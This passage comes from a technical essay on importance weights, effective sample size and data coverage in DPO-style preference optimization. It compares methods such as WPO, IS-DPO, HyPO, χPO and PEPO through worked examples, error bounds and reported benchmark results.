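Ackermann and colleagues liken their exponent of 0.001 to taking a geometric mean of the token ratios on chat responses of 106 tokens. A geometric mean would use an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, so their log weights vary roughly one-ninth as much as they would with length normalization.

On its own, their mixed denominator (90% source, 10% policy), which keeps every ratio below 10, would leave just under 1% of the pairs usable in the 300-token example. With the exponent added, the largest possible weight is $10^{0.001}$, or 1.002, and the mixture hardly matters. They tested several settings on summarization with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and one retraining of the reward model:

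| Exponent | Source share in the denominator | Win rate | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 74.4% | −6.83 |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 74.3% | −6.88 |
| 0.003 | 1.0 | 70.0% | −7.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.0 | 74.3% | −6.87 |
| 0.03 | 1.0 | 72.2% | −7.12 |
| Standard PPO | – | 64.4% | −7.92 |

Every exponent beat PPO, but the results show no trend. An exponent of 0.003 did worse than both 0.001 and 0.01, which is hard to explain except as noise between single runs. PPO scored 64.4% here and 59.6% in the ablation of the method's components, a larger difference than any between the exponents.

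The table omits two informative settings. An exponent of 0 would show how well the same procedure works with equal weights, and the earlier ablation suggests that it would achieve most of the gain. An exponent of 0.1 or more would show whether a substantial correction helps before variance outweighs the benefit. The table shows that the method works with nearly flat weights, but not that such weights are the best compromise.

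### What a cap leaves

Truncation limits variance differently, since it changes only the largest ratios. In the ablation by Nguyen and colleagues, a log cap of 1.0 gave both the highest win rate, about 92% averaged over three random seeds, and the highest KL divergence from the reference policy. A tighter cap therefore lowered the win rate by keeping the policy from learning as much. The ablation provides less evidence about how much damage very large weights do.

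The cap applies to the whole pair, so long responses reach it easily. Two 50-token summaries reach a log ratio of 1 when their tokens are on average 1% more probable than under the reference policy. For two 300-token responses, 0.2% is enough.

In the 300-token example, a log cap of 1 raises the usable fraction from $e^{-24}$ to about 1.3%. Only 0.4% of the pairs reach the cap, but they account for nearly half the total weight. Most of the others have ratios close to zero, which the cap leaves unchanged. The cap stops single pairs from dominating, but a dataset of 63,000 pairs would still be equivalent to only about 800.

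*Ordered Policy Optimization* (Cho and Xu, 2026) uses a tail index $k$ to determine whether the weighted average is reliable. The index describes how slowly the probability of extreme ratios falls. For large $x$, the probability of a ratio above $x$ shrinks roughly as $x^{-1/k}$. The variance is finite if $k$ is below 1/2, and if $k$ is below 1/3, the probability of a large error falls faster as the sample grows. The number of ratios that exceed a limit is a poor indicator of reliability. In the paper's control problem, most ratios lay outside the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the weighted estimate was still reliable.

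In DPO, finite variance is not enough to make the weights usable, because with long responses the variance can be finite and still far too large for any dataset. A lognormal distribution, for example, has a finite variance at any spread, even when the usable fraction is $e^{-24}$.

### The error bound and its largest weight

Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound for a reward model fitted with exact importance ratios. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters fitted to $N$ weighted pairs, with $\theta^*$ again the best ones for the policy's own pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

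$$L_\pi(\tilde\theta)-L_\pi(\theta^*)\;\le\;4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N+W\,C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Here $L_\pi$ is the expected loss on the policy's pairs, $C$ is the largest possible loss on one pair, and $W$ is the largest possible weight. The Rademacher complexity $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measures how well the reward model's family of functions can fit random labels on $N$ pairs, and it shrinks as $N$ grows.

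With equal weights and no shift, the bound is the same but with $W=1$. The factor $W$ appears because a single pair can change the weighted loss by up to $W$ times as much as it could with equal weights. For their 278,496 pairs and $\delta=0.05$, the second term is $0.005\,WC$. Once $W$ reaches about 200, this term alone exceeds the largest possible loss, so the bound is uninformative.

This is a worst-case result, so one rare, very large weight can make it useless even if most weights are moderate. Flattening or capping the weights reduces $W$ but also changes what the fit estimates. With a largest weight of 1.002, the bound looks excellent, but it applies to a fit to a distribution very close to the original data rather than to the policy's responses.

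Its assumptions also fit DPO poorly. They require independent pairs, a bounded loss and a weight function chosen without looking at those pairs. In DPO, the weights come from the policy being trained on those pairs. During the first pass, a pair's weight doesn't depend on its label, because the policy has learned only from earlier pairs. From the second pass on, it does, because training on that label has already changed the likelihood of the pair's responses. The proof that IS-DPO's loss is unbiased also requires the weights to be independent of the labels, but IS-DPO's summarization runs lasted two epochs.

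The target moves with the policy, so there is also no fixed $\theta^*$ to converge to. $W$ can grow as the policy moves away from the reference, and the loss can also be unbounded because DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio with no upper limit. Ackermann and colleagues use a frozen policy, which comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. But that policy learned from a reward model trained on the same pairs, so their weights aren't fully independent of the data.

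### Likelihoods below 1 can still dominate

WPO's basic weight is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. One pair can still dominate, because only the weights' relative sizes matter. If one pair has a weight of $10^{-100}$ and 999 others each have $10^{-110}$, the first has almost all the total weight, and the effective sample size is barely above 1.

Raw likelihoods of long responses behave this way. If two pairs of 300-token responses differ by 0.04 in average log probability per token, their raw weights differ by a factor of 26 billion.

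After length normalization, the loss of precision is moderate. The two pairs of four-token responses worked through for WPO have final weights of 0.95 and 0.057. If each kind makes up half the dataset, the usable fraction is 56%, so the weighted dataset gives about the same precision as the pairs with the higher weight alone. Variance would hardly be noticeable at the usual dataset sizes.

Zhou and colleagues compared forms of the weight and found that the win rate rose as the weights of the policy's own samples clustered more tightly. Lower variance alone can't explain this, because plain DPO's weights are all equal, and so have no variance, yet it had the lowest win rate.

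### Fresh pairs have equal weights

If the current policy generates both responses in every pair, every importance ratio is exactly 1. The weights then add no variance, however long the responses are, and the effective sample size equals the number of pairs. *PipelineRL* (2025) uses this case as its benchmark, where on-policy data has a normalized effective sample size of 1.

In the 300-token example, about 800 fresh pairs would be as precise as 63,000 stored pairs with a log cap of 1, and they would not have the cap's bias. Length normalization flattens the weights and keeps nearly all 63,000 pairs usable, so a small fresh batch would be noisier than the stored pairs. But the fresh batch would represent the policy's own distribution, which the flattened weights barely approach.

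Sampling a finite batch of the policy's possible responses also adds error, which falls with the square root of the batch size. Labels are also noisy, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the lower-reward response some chance of winning. This noise affects stored and fresh pairs equally, and importance ratios don't reduce it. As a policy's responses become more alike, their rewards may also move closer together, which would bring the labels closer to random.

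The ratios are exactly 1 only if the generating software also gives the same probabilities as the training software. In their study of training-inference mismatch, Li and colleagues stored the generating copy of Qwen3-0.6B at lower numerical precision. Without correction, test accuracy was 26.4%, compared with 46.5% for ordinary on-policy training. Correcting with truncated token ratios raised it to 43.2%. The numerical discrepancy stayed roughly constant during training, whereas the gap between an outdated copy and the policy kept growing.

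## Whether weighting can make up for responses missing from the data

A large weight can increase the influence of a response that is rare in the data, but a response that never occurs has no term in the loss to weight. Whether this matters depends on *coverage*, or how much probability the data source gives to the responses that a given policy would produce.

### Two kinds of coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare DPO with online RLHF. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses. *Global coverage* holds if a single constant limits the ratio for every policy, prompt and response:

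$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\text{glo}}$$

*KL-ball coverage* requires such a limit only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference policy. Its constant, $C_{\text{KL}}$, is never larger than $C_{\text{glo}}$ and can be much smaller.

Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs global coverage, while KL-ball coverage is enough for online RLHF. Let $\varepsilon$ be the mean squared error of the reward, implicit or explicit, on the reference policy's responses. Under global coverage, DPO falls short of the best value of the RLHF objective by at most a multiple of $C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Without it, some policies have an equally small error on the data but an objective value of minus infinity. In online RLHF, if the reward model's scores lie between $-R$ and $R$, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, and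 its shortfall is at most a multiple of $C_{\text{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

RLHF and DPO learn from the same labels, but RLHF computes its KL penalty on responses sampled from the policy, while DPO's implicit penalty applies only to responses in the dataset.

### Three responses, one of them missing

Suppose the reference policy writes A and B half the time each and never writes C. The true reward of A is 0.1 higher than that of B, and $\beta=0.1$. The best policy then writes A 73% of the time and B 27%. Compare it with a policy that writes A 7.3% of the time, B 2.7% and C 90%. The only pairs in the data compare A with B, and for these the DPO loss depends on

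$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}=\beta\log\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)}$$

This is 0.1 for both policies, so their losses are identical. Multiplying the loss of every A-B pair by the same positive weight leaves them identical. As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, the policy's behaviour on a response missing from the data remains arbitrary even with infinitely many pairs.

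Song and colleagues' counterexample is stricter because it also requires the implicit rewards to be nearly correct in absolute terms. They lower the implicit rewards of A and B by a small amount $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, which multiplies both probabilities by $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the remaining probability goes to C. At $\beta=0.1$, lowering the rewards by 0.01 gives C a probability of 9.5%, and lowering them by 0.1 gives it 63%. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference policy never generates C. Online RLHF would avoid C, since a finite reward can't offset an infinite KL penalty.

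The starting point and the model's structure determine the probability that training settles on for C. For example, suppose a policy has one adjustable score per response and starts at 5% for A, 85% for B and 10% for C. If the labels rank A above B, each plain gradient step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. By the time A and B are equally likely, C's probability has risen to 19.5%, although no pair contained C. Weights change the size of these steps but not their direction, so a weighted run passes through the same policies.

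WPO's weight falls as probability moves to C. For one-token responses without alignment, it is 0.197 under the best policy and 0.00197 under the policy that writes C 90% of the time. The smaller weight slows further training, as discussed earlier, but it doesn't move probability back from C to A and B.

### Why a nonzero probability is not enough

A language model's softmax never outputs exactly zero, so the support condition for importance sampling always holds and the infinite divergence in the counterexample cannot occur.

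The constants are finite but enormous. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ responses of 200 tokens, so the reference policy must give at least one of them a probability of $10^{-1000}$ or less. A policy that always wrote that response would have a probability ratio to the reference policy of at least $10^{1000}$. The squared error of a fitted reward is roughly inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so the DPO bound would become useful only after about $10^{2000}$ pairs.

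KL-ball coverage has a milder version of this problem. Song and colleagues note that a bounded KL divergence still allows exponentially large ratios between the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities. For example, a policy with a divergence below 1 can write a response 10% of the time even if the reference policy writes it only once in 220,000 attempts.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which DPO fails even though every response has positive probability. The reference policy gives a standard answer half the time and a useless one almost half the time. It also has two rare answers, X and Y, each with a probability of 1 in 2,000 for a dataset of 1,000 pairs. The standard answer has a reward of 0.5 and the useless one 0. One rare answer has a reward of 1 and the other 0, but nobody knows in advance which is which.

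There is about a 13.5% chance that the 2,000 sampled responses contain neither X nor Y. Then "X is good" and "Y is good" fit the data equally well. If X is the good one but fitting happens to yield "Y is good", the DPO policy at $\beta=0.05$ writes Y 96% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy.

Weights cannot prevent the wrong choice, because both hypotheses predict the same preference for every stored pair. IS-DPO's weights might stop training before it reached the final policy, because the weight of a pair of standard and useless answers would be only about 0.0000003 there. But the weight would be just as small if the fit had correctly chosen X, so stopping early would also block the improvement.

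More samples solve the problem here because 1 in 2,000 is not very rare. A response with a probability of one in a billion would take about a billion samples to appear once. If it appeared in a smaller dataset, its exact importance ratio could reduce the effective sample size to nearly 1.

### Whether a weighted loss has a better guarantee

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what any method can learn from pairs sampled from a fixed starting policy. It studies policies of the form $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(\theta\cdot\phi)$, where $\phi$ is a known list of features and $\theta$ their coefficients. For any estimator that uses only those pairs and their labels, the worst-case error in $\theta$ shrinks no faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $C$ measures coverage in terms of the features.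 Minimizing a weighted loss gives such an estimator, so no choice of weights can beat this rate in the worst case.

Ackermann and colleagues' error bound for exact importance ratios has a similar limit. It grows with the largest weight, so it becomes too loose to be useful if a policy often generates responses that the source almost never generated.

At first sight, a theorem by Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, contradicts the need for global coverage. It covers DPO, IPO and several related losses, and requires the data to cover only the best policy, $\pi^*$. If a policy's expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, then

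$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)\big]\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{c}}+\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}}+\frac{e^{R}}{2}\cdot\frac{C\varepsilon}{c}$$

Here $c$ measures the curvature of the loss. The constant $C$ limits how much larger the squared error in log probabilities can be on the best policy's responses than on the data.

Agarwal and colleagues' assumptions resolve the contradiction with Song and colleagues' example. They require every policy's log probabilities to lie within $R/4$ of zero. This gives every response a minimum probability, which rules out the zero probability in the example. For a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability one half, $R$ would have to be at least 555, and $e^R$ would exceed $10^{240}$. Agarwal and colleagues also assume that one policy in the class gives the best possible prediction for every pair. No finite $C$ exists when two available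 policies agree on all the data but differ on a response that the best policy sometimes produces.

Giving more weight to stored responses that the best policy often generates could reduce $C$ in this bound, but uneven weights also leave fewer effective samples, which tends to increase $\varepsilon$. However, WPO and IS-DPO base their weights on the current policy, which may be far from the best one. The choice of loss also matters. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, whereas DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin grows. In a small summarization experiment, Agarwal and colleagues found that the squared loss did better, which is consistent with the bound.

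None of this means that DPO learns nothing about responses it hasn't seen. A language model shares parameters between responses, so a comparison of two answers changes the probabilities of similar ones. Song and colleagues illustrate this with rewards that are linear in two features. If the features of B lie midway between those of A and C, then

$$r(C)=2r(B)-r(A)$$

If the data show that B beats A by 4.5, they also imply that C beats B by 4.5. DPO then correctly raises C's probability while lowering those of A and B. (The reward vector in the paper makes C the worst response instead of the best, but swapping its two entries gives the behaviour that the text describes.)

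They confirmed the effect with 100 artificial responses described by 16 features. The training pairs used 50 of the responses, excluding the best one. DPO raised the probability of the best response and lowered the probabilities of the preferred training responses. In another experiment, with 500 responses and no shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the half missing from the training data, although it had no information about the rewards of those responses.

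Coverage therefore depends on which features the responses share, as well as which exact texts the data contain. Weighting can affect how the model extrapolates by changing which pairs influence the shared parameters most. But whether that improves the guess about C depends on the model, and the data contain no label to check the guess against.

### Methods built for poor coverage

*Hybrid preference optimization* (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, keeps the DPO loss on stored pairs and adds a KL penalty on text the policy generates during training:

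$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The new samples need no labels, only their probabilities under the two policies. Suppose the reference policy generates C once in a million attempts and the current policy generates it 90% of the time. Every sampled C then has a log ratio of 13.7, and the penalty lowers its probability. HyPO has the same kind of guarantee as online RLHF, based on KL-ball coverage. The proof assumes a hard limit on the KL divergence, whereas in practice the user has to choose $\lambda$.

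In summarization experiments with three random seeds, HyPO raised the average win rate over DPO's from 42.2% to 46.4% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The gain for the smaller model is less certain, since the standard deviation between seeds was about 2.5 points for both methods. The KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for the smaller model and from 69 to 49 for the larger one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on UltraFeedback, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 28.4% to 30.7%, but HyPO also penalized length in that experiment, so the KL term may not account for the whole gain. One epoch took 18 hours with HyPO and 3 with DPO.

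The alternatives to HyPO avoid sampling during training through *pessimism*, which means assuming that a poorly covered response is bad until the data show otherwise. The algorithm in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does this directly by building a set of reward models that all fit the data reasonably well, then choosing the policy with the best result under the least favourable of them. This works with partial coverage, but Song and colleagues consider it computationally intractable and hard to scale to language models.

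*Chi-squared preference optimization* (χPO) makes pessimism practical by changing one line of DPO. Huang and colleagues replace $\log\rho$ in the loss, where $\rho$ is the ratio of policy to reference probability, with

$$\rho+\log\rho$$

At $\beta=0.05$, DPO gives a response an implicit reward of 1 only when the response is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, times as probable as under the reference. χPO gives the same reward when the response is only 17 times as probable. χPO's added term corresponds to a penalty on the average of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ over the policy's own responses. That average equals the mean squared importance ratio, whose inverse is the usable fraction of a weighted dataset. χPO therefore discourages the policies that would be hardest to evaluate with the stored data.

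In the rare-answer example, with the same wrong reward, χPO at $\beta=0.05$ would produce Y only about 0.5% of the time and the standard answer 99% of the time. The same $\beta$ gives a stronger penalty in χPO than in DPO, but Huang and colleagues also construct a problem in which DPO cannot match χPO at any $\beta$.

They prove that χPO can compete with any policy $\pi^*$ up to an error that shrinks as

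$$\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}}{n}},\qquad C^{\pi^*}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Unlike global coverage, this involves only the policy chosen for comparison. A policy that always gives the standard answer has a coverage number of 2, so 1,000 pairs are plenty. For a policy that always writes X, the number is 2,000, and the guarantee is too weak to be useful. Pessimism therefore protects against Y but does not help discover X. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the data, that the model can represent the optimal policy, and that implicit rewards are bounded. Reaching this rate also requires choosing $\beta$ based on $C^{\pi^*}$, which is usually unknown.

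Another option is to add a supervised loss that raises the probability of responses from the reference policy or of the preferred responses in the data. Keeping probability on known text leaves less for unseen text. Earlier work proved that this protects against poor coverage if the class of policies is convex, meaning that any average of two available policies is also available. Language models of a fixed size do not form a convex class, and Huang and colleagues show that the guarantee then fails. In their example, each stored response has the same probability under the policy that favours X as under the one that favours Y, so the supervised loss can't distinguish the two policies either.

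All three guarantees require some knowledge of the data source. PEPO, from Barla and colleagues, combines several policies trained on separate parts of the data and doesn't require this knowledge. During training, it also shifts the sigmoid so that each comparison implies a smaller reward difference, with a larger shift for pairs with few labels. Using more policies protects better against a chance error, but each policy learns from less data.

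PEPO's error bound also depends on the coverage of a single comparison policy, but it includes the square of the number of possible responses, which makes it too large to be useful for ordinary text. The proof also relies on dividing repeated comparisons evenly among the policies, while UltraFeedback has about one pair per prompt. In practice, PEPO has to rely on the policies generalizing differently, and taking their minimum won't remove an error that all of them share.

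| Method | Addition to DPO | Required data source | Coverage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPO | KL penalty on fresh samples | Reference policy | All policies in a KL ball |
| χPO | Ratio added to its logarithm | Reference policy | Comparison policy |
| DPO with supervised loss | Likelihood of known responses | Close to a known policy | Comparison policy, if the class is convex |
| PEPO | Agreement between several policies | Any | Comparison policy, without shared parameters |

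Barla and colleagues compared the three pessimistic methods on UltraFeedback. With a Llama 8B model, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2, χPO won 70.7%, and DPO with a supervised loss won 69.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Each figure comes from the method's best epoch, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method best avoids a later decline. The PEPO runs used a token-by-token approximation that the method's theorem doesn't cover.

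A penalty on distance from the starting model can restrict the model too much where the data are good. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proposes POWER-DL, which adjusts the labels during training so that the model stays near its starting point only where coverage is poor. WPO's likelihood weights don't make this distinction, because they measure how likely the policy is to write a response, not how well the data cover that response.

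### How far on-policy sampling reaches

Sampling from the current policy fills some gaps in the data because the policy starts to write the responses whose rewards DPO overestimates. In the example of the rare answers, the overoptimized DPO policy writes Y 96% of the time, so even a few new pairs would contain Y, and a competent judge would mark it as worse than the standard answer.

Kim and colleagues show that on-policy DPO can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In their analysis, each round brings the policy closer to the target, which improves the coverage of the next round's pairs. For a coverage number of one million, a target error of 0.01 and a starting policy at a distance of 10 from the target, offline learning needs about 10 billion pairs and on-policy DPO about 7 million, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

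The first batch still has to be about as large as the coverage number. Kim and colleagues cite earlier proofs that this is unavoidable in the worst case, because a learner can't discover the best response if its starting policy almost never produces it. If a useful kind of answer had a one-in-a-million probability on every prompt, a batch of about 315,000 responses, the size of the one behind WPO's hybrid data, would have a 73% chance of containing none.

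Training can also make an undervalued response harder to find. In the DPO policy that favours Y, the probability of X has fallen from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 500 million. Only two reward functions are possible in this artificial example, so learning that Y is bad would reveal that X is good. With real text, learning that one response is bad seldom identifies the best alternative.

New responses also need reliable labels. Kim and colleagues assume in their proof that the judge gives the true preferences, and note that the policy otherwise converges to the judge's preferences. If the judge is a reward model trained on the stored pairs, as in the online experiments of Tang and colleagues, it has to extrapolate to C just as DPO does.

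A KL penalty limits the effect of a reward model's errors only when they are moderate. Suppose A and B have equal rewards, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy writes C once in a million attempts. The optimal policy writes C 2% of the time if the reward model wrongly scores it 1 point above A and B, and 77% of the time if it wrongly scores it 1.5 points above them. A person or an independent model can correct such errors, but only on responses that they evaluate well. More samples will not fix a judge's consistent preference for a bad style.

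One way to address the exploration problem is to choose some responses for the information they provide. Kim and colleagues propose drawing half of each batch from the policy and half from a fixed distribution designed to cover all the features evenly. In theory, two rounds are enough, no matter how poor the initial coverage is. But the method requires known features and a separate calculation for every prompt, which would be difficult for open-ended text.

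Stored responses from stronger models are a more practical source of answers that the policy would rarely generate itself, which may partly explain why mixing them with on-policy data helps. Likelihood weights reduce this benefit when they downweight preferred responses that are unlikely under the policy, which is another reason to base the weights only on the likelihood of the dispreferred response.
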